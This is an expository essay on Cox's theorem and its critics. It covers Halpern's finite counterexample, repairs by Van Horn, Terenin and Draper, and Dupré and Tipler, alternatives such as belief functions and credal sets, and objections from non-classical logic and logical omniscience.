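The beliefs fix the value of F at only finitely many points. A smooth, increasing surface can pass through all of them as long as no pair of inputs requires two different outputs and larger inputs never require a smaller output. The widely spaced weights ensure the first condition. Halpern ensures the second by making δ so small that the shift never reverses the order of two unequal probabilities. His F is infinitely differentiable, symmetric, and strictly increasing wherever both inputs are above 0. His negation function is 1 − x.

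These beliefs never differ from the original probability by more than δ/19, and δ must be tiny. Given that the actual world is 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 or 12, the probability of "world 2 or world 10" exceeds 3/19, the probability of world 7 within its own group, by only about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰. The shift must not erase that difference, so δ must be below about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹. A computer using the usual 64-bit format would store (3 − δ)/19 and 3/19 as the same number. Other weights would also work, so this figure does not limit how far such beliefs can be from a probability. Halpern conjectured that any function meeting Cox's conditions is in some sense close to a rescaled probability, but he did not say how to measure closeness.

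For any fixed state of information, the agent's beliefs form a probability distribution. The fault appears when the information changes. Learning that world 12 is not actual gives no reason to change the odds between worlds 10 and 11, yet those odds move from (3 − δ) : (2 + δ) to 3 : 2. Cox's condition for "and" does not prevent this, since it requires only that some function F connect the numbers.

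The example refutes several published versions of the theorem, including that of Horvitz and colleagues, whose seven properties do not imply that beliefs follow probability without a further premise. The same problem arises for reasoners who only rank propositions, judging for instance that U given V is at least as probable as U′ given V′. The engineer Terrence Fine had stated a similar theorem for such reasoners in 1973. Halpern ranked propositions by their degrees of belief in the twelve-world example, and the resulting ordering meets Fine's conditions, with a small change to one of them, but still allows no associative F.

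### What Cox had assumed

Halpern's paper made one mistake, which was to list Cox among the authors who had not seen that the associativity equation must hold for all values. Paul Snow (1998), in *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains*, replied that Cox had made this assumption and so escaped the counterexample. In March 1999 Snow told a mailing list that the assumption appears on page 6 of the 1946 article, in the second column, just after equation (8). Halpern (1999), in *Re: Cox's Theorem*, a post to the same list that May, was "embarrassed to admit" that Snow was right.

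Snow (1999), in *counterexample to cox*, took this to mean that Halpern had not produced a counterexample to a theorem of Cox. That is fair to Cox's 1946 article, but it doesn't help those who had been citing the theorem in AI, since most of them had left out the assumption.

Halpern argued in his addendum that assuming associativity over the whole scale makes the theorem less attractive. Cox's own calculation shows that any associative function with continuous second derivatives is multiplication on another scale, whether or not it has anything to do with belief. Assuming associativity over the whole scale therefore means assuming most of the product rule. Without R4, the only argument for this assumption is that the associativity equation holds at the points where beliefs fall.

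The negation function S raises the same difficulty. Cox's proof of the sum rule used two identities for S, a short one from double negation and a longer one from the example of rain without wind. Both hold for values that actually occur, but Cox needed them for all values. Halpern found it hard to see the longer one as a natural requirement, and he complained that nobody except Paris had mentioned it. He showed that Cox's argument uses more than associativity, but he did not prove that associativity alone is too weak. In a 1978 restatement, Cox avoided the issue by setting S(x) = 1 − x, which assumes the sum rule outright.

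The theorem does hold for finite domains if we assume associativity and both identities everywhere, along with continuity and strict increase. This repair is the most direct but the least persuasive, because it constrains F and S at values that none of the agent's beliefs ever take. In a final post, *Re: counterexample to cox*, Halpern (1999) asked only that people who use such arguments list their assumptions carefully. He added that he was nonetheless "a fan of probability".

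### Whether density is too much to ask

Paris closed the gap with a density requirement much like R4, but no finite set of worlds can satisfy that requirement. Halpern pointed out that many problems in AI have finite domains. Terenin and Draper noted that versions of the theorem that need density do not cover even a roll of two dice.

One of Van Horn's two replies is his original reason for R4, that a logic should work on any subject. Mathematics would have made little progress if every new topic had needed its own rules of inference. On this view, the same F and S serve for dice, diseases and burglar alarms, and the required triples only have to occur somewhere among all these subjects, so the dice do not have to supply a dense set of plausibilities by themselves. Halpern proved that this works even if every domain in the family is finite, provided there are infinitely many of them. In his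 original paper he had called it perhaps the most reasonable of the additional assumptions. He also thought it fitted Jaynes, who wanted to reach infinite sets only as limits of finite ones.

Van Horn's other reply is that one proposition can have infinitely many plausibilities even in a single finite domain. A proposition's plausibility depends on the agent's state of information as well as on the propositions the agent can express, and information can vary continuously. For example, the plausibility that a radioactive atom will decay within an hour depends on its half-life, which could be any positive number.

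He also offered a geometrical example. Let B be the proposition that a point lies on the vertical leg of a right triangle, given only that it lies on the perimeter. As the leg grows relative to the base, B becomes steadily more plausible. Van Horn says that B approaches certainty, but this is a mistake if equal lengths get equal plausibility, because the hypotenuse grows along with the leg and keeps the plausibility of B below 1/2. The example still works, because "not B" covers the upper half of the scale.

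*The Inference Framework* (2022) similarly replies to Halpern that the theorem needs a continuous scale of belief, but a finite set of propositions does not have to fill it. This shows that a finite domain is compatible with a continuous scale, but it does not explain why F should be associative at points on the scale that the agent never uses. Van Horn's reply explains this by noting that a change in the agent's information could bring its beliefs to those points.

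The density assumption also rules out belief with only finitely many degrees, and Halpern counted this against every version of the theorem he knew. Van Horn replied that Halpern had never explained why anyone would want only finitely many degrees. People who build machines have a reason, because every physical memory is finite.

Halpern's counterexample requires the same plausibilities to occur in different groups of worlds, so another way to avoid it would be to rule out such repetition. Nir Friedman, who worked with Halpern, conjectured that the theorem holds in any finite domain where essentially all degrees of belief are distinct. This condition would exclude a fair die, whose faces all have the same plausibility.

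### One coin is enough

Halpern's agent runs into a problem as soon as it has to reason about something new. Suppose it acquires a bent coin that lands heads with plausibility 3/5, whichever world is actual, and considers the proposition "world 4 and heads", given that the actual world is 4, 5 or 6.

The agent can calculate the plausibility of "world 4 and heads" in two ways. It can combine the plausibility of world 4, which is 5/19, with 3/5 for heads, and the fourth row of the table gives (3 − δ)/19. Or it can first find the plausibility of "world 4 and heads" given "4 or 5", which is F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11, and combine that with 11/19 for "4 or 5". The third row then gives 3/19. With the coin included, the calculation uses 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 together, and the result depends on the order in which the agent combines them. The proposition cannot have both plausibilities, so the agent must give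 up F or have no opinion about the coin.

Halpern turned this idea into a version of the theorem. If a finite domain can be enlarged, for example with a long enough series of coin tosses, until it satisfies density and the other conditions, then the beliefs about the original domain can also be rescaled into probabilities. Savage's theory of preference contains a similar assumption. Halpern objected that the agent must form beliefs about events that don't interest it, while still satisfying all the rules. This seems a reasonable requirement for a general reasoner, since its rules for belief should still hold when it considers an irrelevant coin toss.

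Stefan Arnborg and Gunnar Sjödin reached a similar result by dividing the propositions the agent already has. Their condition, "refinability", roughly requires that an agent can split a case into finer cases without learning anything about the rest. If Halpern's agent splits world 4 into two parts in the ratio 3 to 2, the same contradiction arises as with the coin. Van Horn reports that they also replaced the negation function with the requirement that, when A and B exclude each other, the plausibility of "A or B" rises strictly with the plausibility of each. A drawback of refinability is that every case, even the face of a die, must be open to further division.

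Terenin and Draper assume that if an agent's beliefs about one roll of the dice satisfy the axioms, there must also be consistent beliefs about two rolls, with F giving the plausibility of A on the first and B on the second. Repeating this as often as necessary supplies the missing triples, so the dice are no longer a counterexample. The repetitions must be independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on another. Real repetitions often don't meet this condition. For example, after ten heads, a sensible person suspects the coin. The axiom should therefore be read as saying that independent copies are conceivable, which makes it closely resemble the coin assumption.

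Their other new premise is sequential continuity, the axiom about rising sequences of propositions from which they derive countable additivity. According to *Beyond Finite Additivity*, Kolmogorov's own continuity axiom is equivalent to countable additivity given his other axioms, so much of the countable additivity in the theorem's conclusion is already assumed in the premise. The premise also rules out a fair lottery over all whole numbers. *On rereading Savage* (2021) notes that Savage knew of no argument for requiring countable additivity, and that the mathematician Villegas later obtained it for Savage's system, also by adding a continuity condition.

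Terenin and Draper also claim to prove that F is strictly increasing, which others assume. Whether the proof works on a finite domain depends on how one reads the sequential continuity axiom. Every increasing sequence of propositions in a finite domain is eventually constant, so the axiom excludes very little unless it also requires a strictly weaker proposition to be strictly more plausible.

Suppose a reasoner has only three grades of plausibility: 0 for what its information rules out, 1 for what its information guarantees, and 1/2 for everything else. Its conjunction function is the minimum, its negation function is 1 − x, and the same three grades work for any number of repetitions. This reasoner satisfies the axioms if they allow a proposition to be weakened without becoming more plausible. But it gives 1/2 to each face of a die and also to "even", so any rescaling would give "even"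 the same positive probability as each of the three faces it includes, when it should have their sum. A derivation of probability must therefore assume strict increase somewhere. *The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) deliberately omits this premise and requires only that F never decrease, so its axioms admit both probability and possibility theory, which uses the minimum.

### Replacing the proof

Two further versions avoid the associativity equation. Dupré and Tipler, in *The Cox Theorem: Unknowns and Plausible Value*, extend the theory from propositions to "unknowns", which are quantities whose value the reasoner may not know, such as Beethoven's weight on his fifth birthday. Given information C, each unknown X has a plausible value. A proposition A has an indicator, an unknown that equals 1 if A is true and 0 if A is false, and the plausibility of A is the plausible value of its indicator.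 The product rule needs two main assumptions:

- Rescaling: if X is multiplied by a number, its plausible value is multiplied by the same number.
- Dependence: the plausible value of X times the indicator of A, given C, depends only on the plausible value of X given A and C.

The proof takes a few lines. Let x be the plausible value of X given A and C. The known number x has the same plausible value as X on that information, so by dependence, replacing X with x in the product of X and the indicator of A doesn't change the product's plausible value. By rescaling, that value is x times the plausibility of A. If X is the indicator of B, this is the product rule. The sum rule follows if plausible values also respect changes of zero point, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, because the indicator of "not A" is 1 minus the indicator of A.

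Dupré and Tipler point out that Halpern's F violates rescaling, the requirement that multiplying the first input by a number multiplies the output by the same number. With rescaling, F(x, y) = x × F(1, y) = xy. This derivation doesn't require continuity or density, so the result holds even for a domain of twelve worlds like Halpern's.

The axioms require a plausible value to behave like an average. Dupré and Tipler introduce it as a best guess, which could equally be a median, the middle value in order of size. A median rescales with a change of units, as an average does, but it violates the dependence axiom. Suppose that if A is true, X is certainly 10, while Y is 0, 10 or 100 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Given A, both have median 10. If A has probability 0.8, the median of X times the indicator of A is 10, but the median of Y times the indicator is 0. Someone who guesses by medians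 therefore has no reason to accept the dependence axiom. Guessing by averages satisfies it, but anyone who does so is already using probability. The axioms also fix the scale, so they exclude the robot that reports the squares of probabilities, which Cox would have allowed.

Van Horn's later theorem, in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, does not even assume that plausibilities are real numbers. It has four requirements, each modelled on a property of ordinary logic:

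- Logically equivalent premises, and propositions that are equivalent given the premise, get the same plausibility.
- Defining a new symbol does not affect propositions that do not mention it.
- Adding irrelevant information to the premise changes nothing.
- If the premise guarantees that B is true whenever A is, but not the reverse, A is strictly less plausible than B.

These requirements determine numerical values as well as rules. The probability of A given X is the number of combinations of truth values that make both A and X true, divided by the number that make X true. For example, three of the four combinations for a and b make "a or b" true, and a is true in two of those three, so a has probability 2/3 given "a or b". This is the classical definition of probability as favourable cases divided by possible cases, but here it is a theorem.

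The argument begins by giving each possible combination its own symbol, so that every question becomes a draw from an urn. Since renaming the balls changes nothing, all draws are equally plausible. Adding irrelevant detail makes it possible to compare urns of different sizes. For example, one ball in two can be compared with two balls in three by dividing each ball in the first urn into three and each ball in the second into two. Both urns then hold six balls, of which three count in the first and four in the second. By the last requirement, four of six is more plausible than three of six. The urns come from earlier work by Clayton and Waddington, who needed eleven assumptions but derived both density and strict increase from them.

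A form of the density assumption remains in Van Horn's theorem, where the richness that Paris required of the plausibilities is required of the language instead. The theorem assumes an unlimited supply of symbols and a single plausibility function for all subjects, and one cannot avoid its conclusion by limiting the vocabulary.

A more serious drawback is that the premise must state everything the agent knows as propositions. Van Horn leaves open whether this is always possible for softer information, such as a tendency of two things to occur together. Counting cases also makes learning difficult. If the premise is only that it was sunny on nine days, the tenth day is sunny in half of the remaining combinations, so the probability of sun that day is still 1/2. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had considered and rejected this way of assigning probabilities. To learn from the nine days, an agent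 needs further premises that connect one day with another.

### Which version suits which agent

The best premise for a general-purpose agent is that one rule for combining plausibilities applies in every domain. Its designers cannot list in advance every proposition it will meet, and they would want the same rule whatever the subject. Universality requires little more than this. Peharz intends this kind of generality for his core language for AI, and de Vries for his robots, so both should find the premise easy to accept. It should still be listed as an assumption, because without it Cox's other conditions are not enough to require probability.

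If such an agent must also weigh infinitely many hypotheses, such as every possible value of a physical constant, Terenin and Draper's continuity axiom gives it the countable additivity that standard statistical theory uses. Van Horn's 2017 theorem suits a program whose knowledge is entirely explicit, such as one that reasons from a list of logical constraints, better than one that learns from data.

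An agent with a fixed, finite vocabulary is a harder case, and whether Halpern's counterexample applies to it depends on the information it receives. A diagnostic program may cover only twelve diseases but receive test results of any strength. The plausibilities of those twelve propositions can then vary over the whole scale, so Van Horn's second reply applies. If the program instead works from one unchanging table of beliefs, it is in the same position as Halpern's agent. Its designer can then either assume the equations for F and S or adopt the axioms of Dupré and Tipler. Adopting the axioms is more sensible if the program already works with average costs or doses. But a designer who does so can no longer claim to have derived probability from logic and a few modest conditions on belief, because averaging is one of the premises.

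None of these versions holds exactly for beliefs of finite precision. Suppose a program multiplies plausibilities and rounds to two decimal places after each step. Given 0.85, 0.65 and 0.95, it gets 0.52 if it multiplies the first two first, and 0.53 if it multiplies the last two first. The program breaks the associativity equation with beliefs it actually holds, and by far more than Halpern's δ. Strict increase fails too. Each further toss of a fair coin should make an unbroken run of heads less plausible, which requires infinitely many values, but in the usual 64-bit format the probability of 1,075 heads in a row rounds to 0, the value for a contradiction. Storing logarithms only postpones the problem. The theorem therefore describes the exact beliefs that such a program approximates. Whether beliefs that nearly meet the requirements must be nearly probabilities is a separate question,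 and Halpern's conjecture about closeness does not settle it.

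## Whether belief must be a single number

A program that rounds its beliefs still gives each proposition one number. Many critics of the theorem object to representing a belief with a single number at all. R1 requires (A|X) to be a single real number, and R3 requires the number for "not A" to be a function of the number for A.

Given any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Under R1, a reasoner must therefore rank any two propositions, even unrelated ones, or count them as exactly equally plausible. This requirement, called universal comparability, would oblige someone to compare the plausibility of "there is life around the star Sirius" with that of "the next ball will be white", when the ball comes from a bag with 50 white and 50 black balls.

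Many people would decline to rank the proposition about Sirius against the proposition that a ball drawn from the bag is white, which is different from judging them equally plausible. If one black ball is replaced with a white one, so that the bag holds 51 white balls, anyone who had judged the two equal would now find drawing a white ball more plausible. Someone who still cannot rank them never thought them equal. No real number describes that person's belief about Sirius, because it would have to equal the probability of drawing a white ball both before and after the swap, and those probabilities differ.

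R1 is therefore an assumption more about how plausibilities are ordered than about how they are stored. A machine could store 0.30 and 0.75 as one number by alternating their digits, which gives 0.3705, but the size of that number would not measure how plausible anything was.

R3 excludes pairs of numbers more directly. Suppose a reasoner keeps one number for how strongly the evidence supports A and another for how strongly it supports "not A". Before any evidence arrives, both are 0. After evidence against A, the first is still 0 and the second is high. The first number does not determine the second, so there is no function S. For this reason, Van Horn accepts that whether R3 is justified depends on whether R1 is. A proof that assumes R1 and R3 begs the question against anyone who uses pairs, because its conclusions apply only to people who have already agreed to use one number.

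### Four alternatives and one broken machine

A machine has stopped because exactly one part has failed: the motor, the pump or the valve. A diagnostic unit flashes a code, but its meaning depends on the unit's mode, which nobody can see. The unit has a 30% chance of being in fine mode, where the code means "motor", a 50% chance of being in coarse mode, where the code means "motor or pump", and a 20% chance of being broken, in which case the code means nothing.

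Belief functions come from the work of the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. They start from masses, which are non-negative numbers on non-empty sets of possibilities and add up to 1. The mass on a set measures the evidence that the truth lies somewhere in the set, without any hint of where. Here the set {motor} has mass 0.3, {motor, pump} has 0.5, and the set of all three parts has 0.2. Each proposition A then gets two numbers:

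- Bel(A), the belief in A, is the total mass of the sets that lie wholly inside A.
- Pl(A) is the total mass of the sets that overlap A, which equals 1 − Bel(not A).

Shafer's name for Pl is "plausibility", but it is not the plausibility (A|X) of Cox's theorem.

| Which part failed | Bel | Pl |
|---|---|---|
| Motor | 0.3 | 1 |
| Pump | 0 | 0.7 |
| Valve | 0 | 0.2 |
| Motor or pump | 0.8 | 1 |
| Motor or valve | 0.3 | 1 |
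| Pump or valve | 0 | 0.7 |

The pair (Bel, Pl) violates R1. Using only Bel satisfies R1 but violates R3, because "pump" and "valve" both have belief 0 while their negations have beliefs 0.3 and 0.8. Using only Pl fails in the same way, because "motor" and "motor or pump" both have plausibility 1 while their negations have plausibilities 0.7 and 0.2. If all the mass were on single parts, Bel and Pl would be equal and would form an ordinary probability.

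Possibility theory, which Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed, gives each case a degree of possibility from 0 to 1, with at least one case at 1. A proposition's possibility is the highest degree among the cases that make it true, and its necessity is 1 minus the possibility of its negation. If the motor has a degree of 1, the pump 0.7 and the valve 0.2, possibility and necessity equal the values in the Pl and Bel columns. They match because the code's three readings are nested, each set inside the next. They would not match with masses of 0.5 on {motor} and 0.5 on {pump}, because "motor or pump" would have a Pl of 1, while the maximum rule would give it a possibility of only 0.5.

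Possibility theory fails R3 because one of A and "not A" must have possibility 1, but the other can have any value. Dubois and Prade call the two "but weakly linked" in a passage that Van Horn quotes. Halpern took a different system from Dubois and Prade, the minimum-rule system, which satisfies both R1 and R3.

Lower and upper probabilities also give each proposition two numbers, with the upper probability of A equal to 1 minus the lower probability of "not A". The statistician Peter Walley interpreted the lower probability of A as the most that someone would pay for a ticket worth £1 if A is true, and the upper probability as the least for which they would sell one. With the figures in the table, a person would pay up to 30p for a ticket on the motor, would not sell one for less than £1, and would not trade at prices in between. A single probability requires the two prices to be equal,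 so a gap between them violates R1.

A credal set is a set of probability distributions, and some authors also require it to contain every weighted average of its members. The lower probability of A is its lowest probability in the set, and the upper probability is its highest. For the machine, the set contains every distribution that gives the motor at least 0.3 and the valve at most 0.2. One member gives the motor 0.3, the pump 0.7 and the valve 0, and another gives them 0.8, 0 and 0.2. The pump is more probable than the valve in the first and less probable in the second, so the set does not rank them, and universal comparability fails.

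Credal sets can express more than the pairs can. If an engineer adds that the pump is at least as likely to fail as the valve, this removes the second distribution and settles the ranking, but every range in the table stays the same. Credal sets also cover cases that belief functions cannot. Suppose two fair coins may be linked in some unknown way, and let A and B be heads on the first and second coin. A and B each have probability 1/2, but the probability of both can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2, so "A or B" has a lower probability of 1/2. Belief functions require Bel(A or B) to be at least Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A and B), which is 1/2 + 1/2 − 0 = 1.

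Suppose an inspector then rules out the motor. Dempster's rule for belief functions discards the mass on {motor}, reduces {motor, pump} to {pump}, and rescales what is left. The pump then has a Bel of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and a Pl of 1. Updating each distribution in the credal set by Bayes' rule gives the pump a probability anywhere from 0 to 1. For example, the distribution with 0.8 on the motor and 0.2 on the valve becomes one with 1 on the valve and 0 on the pump. Dempster's rule assumes, as the credal set does not, that the inspection rules out the fine mode but leaves the odds between the coarse mode and a broken unit at 5 to 2.

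Under Dempster's rule, Pl even obeys the product rule. For example, "pump or valve" has a Pl of 0.7, and "pump" has a Pl of 1 given "pump or valve". Their product is 0.7, which is the Pl of "pump". But the Pl of a proposition doesn't determine the Pl of its negation. Someone who reports only Pl therefore rejects R3, and so loses the sum rule but keeps the product rule.

### Life around Sirius

Shafer wanted two numbers mainly because he thought one number represents ignorance badly. In an example that Van Horn discusses, Shafer asked whether there are living beings in orbit around Sirius. Someone with no idea might list two possibilities, life and no life, and give each 1/2. Or they might list three: life, planets without life, and no planets. Equal shares now give life 1/3, although nobody has learned anything about Sirius. A belief function that puts all its mass on the full list avoids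 this problem by giving life a Bel of 0 and a Pl of 1 on either list.

Van Horn replies that the lists express different information, an argument he believes came from Jaynes. Life and planets can each be present or absent, which makes four cases. The list of three omits "life but no planets", so whoever wrote it knew that life needs planets. Without that knowledge, there are four equally probable cases, two of them with life, so the probability of life is again 1/2. The knowledge rules out one of the two cases with life, which leaves a probability of 1/3. The counting rule in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* gives the same two values, 1/2 from an empty premise and 1/3 once the premise contains "life implies planets".

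The reply shows that the two numbers are consistent, but it is less useful to an agent that must draw up its own list. Such an agent probably knew that life needs planets before anyone mentioned Sirius, so its information is the same whether or not it writes the fact down. Jaynes's demand to use all relevant evidence means it must include the fact, but many other facts qualify too. For example, life takes time to develop, so the system must also be old enough. With both requirements in the premise, only one of the five remaining combinations includes life, and the probability drops to 1/5. A third requirement, unrelated to the others, lowers it to 1/9.

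Other facts raise the probability of life around Sirius. Bacteria are living beings, so "there are bacteria around Sirius" implies life. If that is the only premise, life is present in two of the three remaining combinations of truth values and gets a probability of 2/3. None of these facts gives any new information about Sirius, and an agent with ordinary knowledge could keep adding them indefinitely, so its answer would depend on where it stopped.

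Van Horn also points out that people are rarely completely ignorant. An agent that knew how often stars have planets could use that frequency and would depend less on its list. This helps with planets, because astronomers have data on them, but it helps much less with how often life arises on them. Other rules for choosing a prior are also sensitive to how the problem is described.

### Defences of a single number

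Van Horn's last defence of R1 is practical. A single number is simple, and it comes with a rule for decisions, which is to choose the act with the highest expected utility (the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). A range of probabilities does not always identify such an act. If replacing the pump gains £200 when the pump is at fault and loses £100 otherwise, the expected gain runs from −£100 to +£110 across the original credal set, so the agent needs another rule. Van Horn adds that simplicity counts only if the resulting theory is satisfactory, and the critics deny that it is.

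A Bayesian can answer part of the complaint about ignorance without a second number. The first draw has probability 1/2 of being white from the bag of 50 white and 50 black balls, and also from a bag of 100 balls in an unknown mixture, where every number of white balls from 0 to 100 is equally probable. If the first ball is white and is put back, the probability that the next is white stays at 1/2 for the known bag but rises to 0.67 for the unknown one. So knowledge and ignorance still differ in the probabilities the agent gives to other propositions. Van Horn concedes that this only moves the problem, because the agent now needs a distribution over mixtures that represents ignorance, and statisticians have proposed many without agreeing on one.

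At the start of his book, Jaynes wrote that he could see no possibility of a consistent theory without something equivalent to real-number plausibilities. Credal sets, which represent belief with a set of probability distributions, are a counterexample. Each distribution obeys the rules of probability, and keeping several does not create a contradiction. In his appendix on comparability, Jaynes made a weaker, more pragmatic case. He argued that the starting number hardly matters because later evidence will correct it, and that numbers are too useful to give up. He also conceded that partially ordered plausibilities, where some pairs of propositions have no ranking, may be reasonable. The argument from later evidence works best for questions that come up repeatedly. A robot that must act on a question like the one about Sirius before any evidence arrives can't rely on later evidence to correct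 its starting number.

### The case for incomparability

Jaynes took his notation A|B partly from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who rejected universal comparability. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes described someone setting out for a walk when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. He denied that rain must be more likely than not, less likely than not, or exactly as likely as not, and thought the walker might as well decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella. The test with the extra white ball supports Keynes. If the two signs had balanced exactly, a slightly lower barometer would make rain more likely than not, but the walker would still be unable to say whether it was.

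The philosopher Isaac Levi treated the issue as one of suspending judgement in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974). In Levi's view, an inquirer who has no good reason to rule out a distribution should keep it in the credal set. He distinguished this from imprecise measurement, where a person has an exact degree of belief but has not worked out what it is. Better questioning would narrow the range in that case, but if the person has no exact degree of belief, only more evidence or argument can.

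In *A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making* (2010), the philosopher James Joyce argued against the Bayesian treatment of the unknown bag, on the grounds that any single distribution commits the believer to definite opinions that the evidence does not support. Equal probabilities for the 101 mixtures, for instance, imply a probability of about 10% that the bag holds more than 90 white balls. Someone who knows nothing about the bag has no grounds for choosing 10% over 2% or 30%. This is a good objection to using the flat distribution to represent ignorance, though a Bayesian can still defend that distribution as a convenient starting point.

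Walley wanted the gap between the two prices to reflect how little a person knows, and in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996) he gave a formula that does this. If n of N draws from a bag have been red, the probability that the next draw is red lies between n/(N + s) and (n + s)/(N + s), where s is a fixed positive number. With s = 2, the range runs from 0 to 1 before the first draw. After 6 reds in 10 draws it is 0.50 to 0.67, and after 600 in 1,000 it is 0.599 to 0.601. The ranges do not depend on how many colours are listed, so the Sirius problem does not arise.

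The agent must choose s, which the evidence does not determine. It cannot avoid this choice by admitting every possible prior, because the range of probabilities would then never narrow. However many draws the agent sees, some priors in that set are so concentrated that the draws barely change them.

### Comparability as a conclusion

*From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* does not assume that any two plausibilities can be compared, which makes its argument more persuasive than one that does. It allows plausibilities to be pairs that are only partially ordered, but its four requirements imply that they are ordered like fractions from 0 to 1.

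Much of the argument depends on treating all symbols alike. Let a be a proposition that the premise does not mention, and let s be a new symbol defined as "not a". Adding a definition changes nothing, so "not a" is as plausible as s. But the same definition can be read as defining a as "not s", so s is just another symbol about which the premise contains no information. All such symbols are equally plausible, so "not a" is exactly as plausible as a. A credal set in which a has probability 0.3 in one distribution and 0.7 in another leaves a and "not a" unranked, which violates the requirements.

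Pairs of Bel and Pl values also violate the requirement that a proposition be strictly less plausible than any weaker proposition it implies. "The pump failed" implies "the pump or the valve failed" but not the reverse, yet both have a Bel of 0 and a Pl of 0.7. A defender of credal sets can answer this by comparing the two propositions within each distribution, where "the pump failed" is never more probable than "the pump or the valve failed".

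The symmetry between a and "not a" is harder to avoid, but it applies only if the premise states everything the reasoner knows. Keynes's walker, for example, has a feel for barometers and clouds that would be hard to put into propositions.

Snow thought the dispute rested on a misreading of Cox. In his 1999 post he complained that later writers had turned Cox's work into a law requiring everyone to use a single distribution, although Cox held other views. He added that many popular non-Bayesian schemes fit within Cox's notion of reasonable belief. The broken machine example partly supports him, since every number in the table is a lower or upper bound on a set of ordinary distributions, each of which obeys Cox's rules. But this reading fails for belief functions after the inspection. Dempster's rule then gives the pump a Bel of 0.71, while applying Cox's rules to each distribution in the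 set gives a lower bound of 0.

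## Classical logic, limited computation and logical uncertainty

Belief functions, possibility theory and credal sets give up R1 or R3 but keep R2, the requirement that plausibility agree with propositional logic. They assign numbers to sets of possibilities, and logically equivalent propositions correspond to the same set. An engineer who uses any of these schemes must therefore give "the motor or the pump has failed" the same numbers as "the motor and the pump are not both sound". Some philosophers object to R2 because they doubt that classical logic suits every subject. Another objection is that, even where it does, no machine has the computing resources to work out all its consequences.

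### Excluded middle

In *The Philosophical Significance of Cox's Theorem* (2004), Mark Colyvan argued that the theorem assumes the law of excluded middle, which makes "A or not A" certain for every A. Some logicians reject this law for vague statements, such as "Jim is tall" when Jim is a borderline case. Intuitionists reject it in mathematics because they count a statement as true only if someone can prove it, and a statement may have neither a proof nor a refutation. Colyvan concluded that Cox had not shown probability to be the only coherent way to handle uncertainty, since someone who uses another logic has no reason to accept R2.

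Intuitionistic logic mainly undermines the sum rule, because the proof of that rule treats "not not A" as equivalent to A, which intuitionists reject. The proof does this once to get S(S(x)) = x, and again in the example of rain and wind, where it treats the negation of "no rain" as rain. Intuitionists accept only that three negations are equivalent to one, so S(S(x)) = x would hold just for the plausibilities of negated statements. The proof of the product rule only regroups "A and B and C", which intuitionists allow. *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* (2003), by the philosopher Brian Weatherson, describes a calculus in which the probabilities of A and "not A" can add up to less than 1, much as they can with Shafer's Bel.

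Van Horn deals with vagueness by restricting the theorem to statements that are either true or false. Someone who has only seen Jim sitting at a table may be unsure whether he is over six feet tall, but could find out by measuring him. No measurement would settle whether a man of five foot eleven is tall. A machine given a vague report can reason about the fact that the report was made. "Mary said that Jim is tall" is true or false, and it is evidence about Jim's height. The machine can also treat a vague statement such as "Jim has a beard" as simply true or false, as an engineering approximation.

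Colyvan's main point stands, because this reply limits the theorem to subjects where classical logic holds. The limit matters little for a robot, since its sensor readings and the remarks it hears either occur or do not. The reply is less effective against the intuitionists, whose examples are precise. To answer them, a Bayesian has to maintain that every mathematical statement is true or false even if nobody can ever find out which, and common sense does not settle whether that is so.

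### Quantifiers

David Chapman, a former AI researcher, objects in his online essay *Probability theory does not extend logic* that Cox's theorem extends only the propositional calculus, although Jaynes presented probability as an extension of logic. The propositional calculus combines whole statements without representing their internal structure. It lacks the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", which give modern logic most of its power. In the propositional calculus, "all men are mortal", "Socrates is a man" and "Socrates is mortal" are three unrelated atoms, so Cox's rules would let a reasoner give the first two probability 1 and the third probability 0.

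When there are only finitely many things to talk about, the answer is easy, because "every machine is running" is just a long "and". For infinite domains, a reasoner can treat each quantified sentence as an atom and add the laws of quantifiers to its information. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, do exactly this. Once the reasoner's information includes "if all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, then Socrates is mortal", Cox's rules force the right conclusion. The logician Haim Gaifman had already shown in 1964 that probabilities for such sentences form a proper distribution over the worlds that the axioms allow, provided that they meet three conditions:

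- Every theorem has probability 1.
- Every sentence that the axioms refute has probability 0.
- If the axioms prove that A and B are not both true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities.

So probability covers quantifiers, though Chapman is right that Cox's theorem alone does not establish this. These conditions also do not fully determine the probability of a generalisation. "Every swan is white" can be no more probable than any finite list of its instances, but it may be much less probable than every such list, just as a lottery over all whole numbers can satisfy finite additivity without countable additivity. Gaifman suggested an extra rule that sets the probability of a generalisation equal to the limit of the probabilities of longer and longer lists of its instances.

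### From tautologies to logical omniscience

Van Horn calls A and B equivalent when "A if and only if B" is a tautology, and he notes that this is decidable. A program can check every combination of truth values for the atomic propositions. With 300 atomic propositions, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Programs called SAT solvers avoid checking every combination and can handle many practical formulas with millions of variables, but every known solver takes exponentially long on some inputs. A machine therefore cannot always satisfy R2 in practice, even for propositional logic.

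If B implies A, then "A and B" is equivalent to B, so the product rule gives A probability 1 given B. A reasoner who is certain of the axioms must therefore be certain of every theorem. Such a reasoner would have given Fermat's last theorem probability 1 in 1993, a year before mathematicians had a proof. Philosophers call this "logical omniscience". It is unattainable even in principle, because work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936 implies that no program can tell, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it follows from the axioms.

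An agent that has not worked out a sum can assign inconsistent probabilities. Suppose it has not worked out 298 + 587 and gives probability 1/2 to the total being 885. It is certain that 298 + 0 = 298, and certain of each of the 587 steps that follow, each adding 1 to the second number and 1 to the total. By the product rule, the conjunction of these 588 statements has probability 1, and it implies that the total is 885, so the agent cannot consistently keep both its certainties and its 1/2. To keep the 1/2, it must give the 588 statements probabilities of being false that add up to at least 1/2, which means at least one of those probabilities must be about 0.00085 or more. But the steps are all instances of one rule, and the agent has no reason to doubt any of them.

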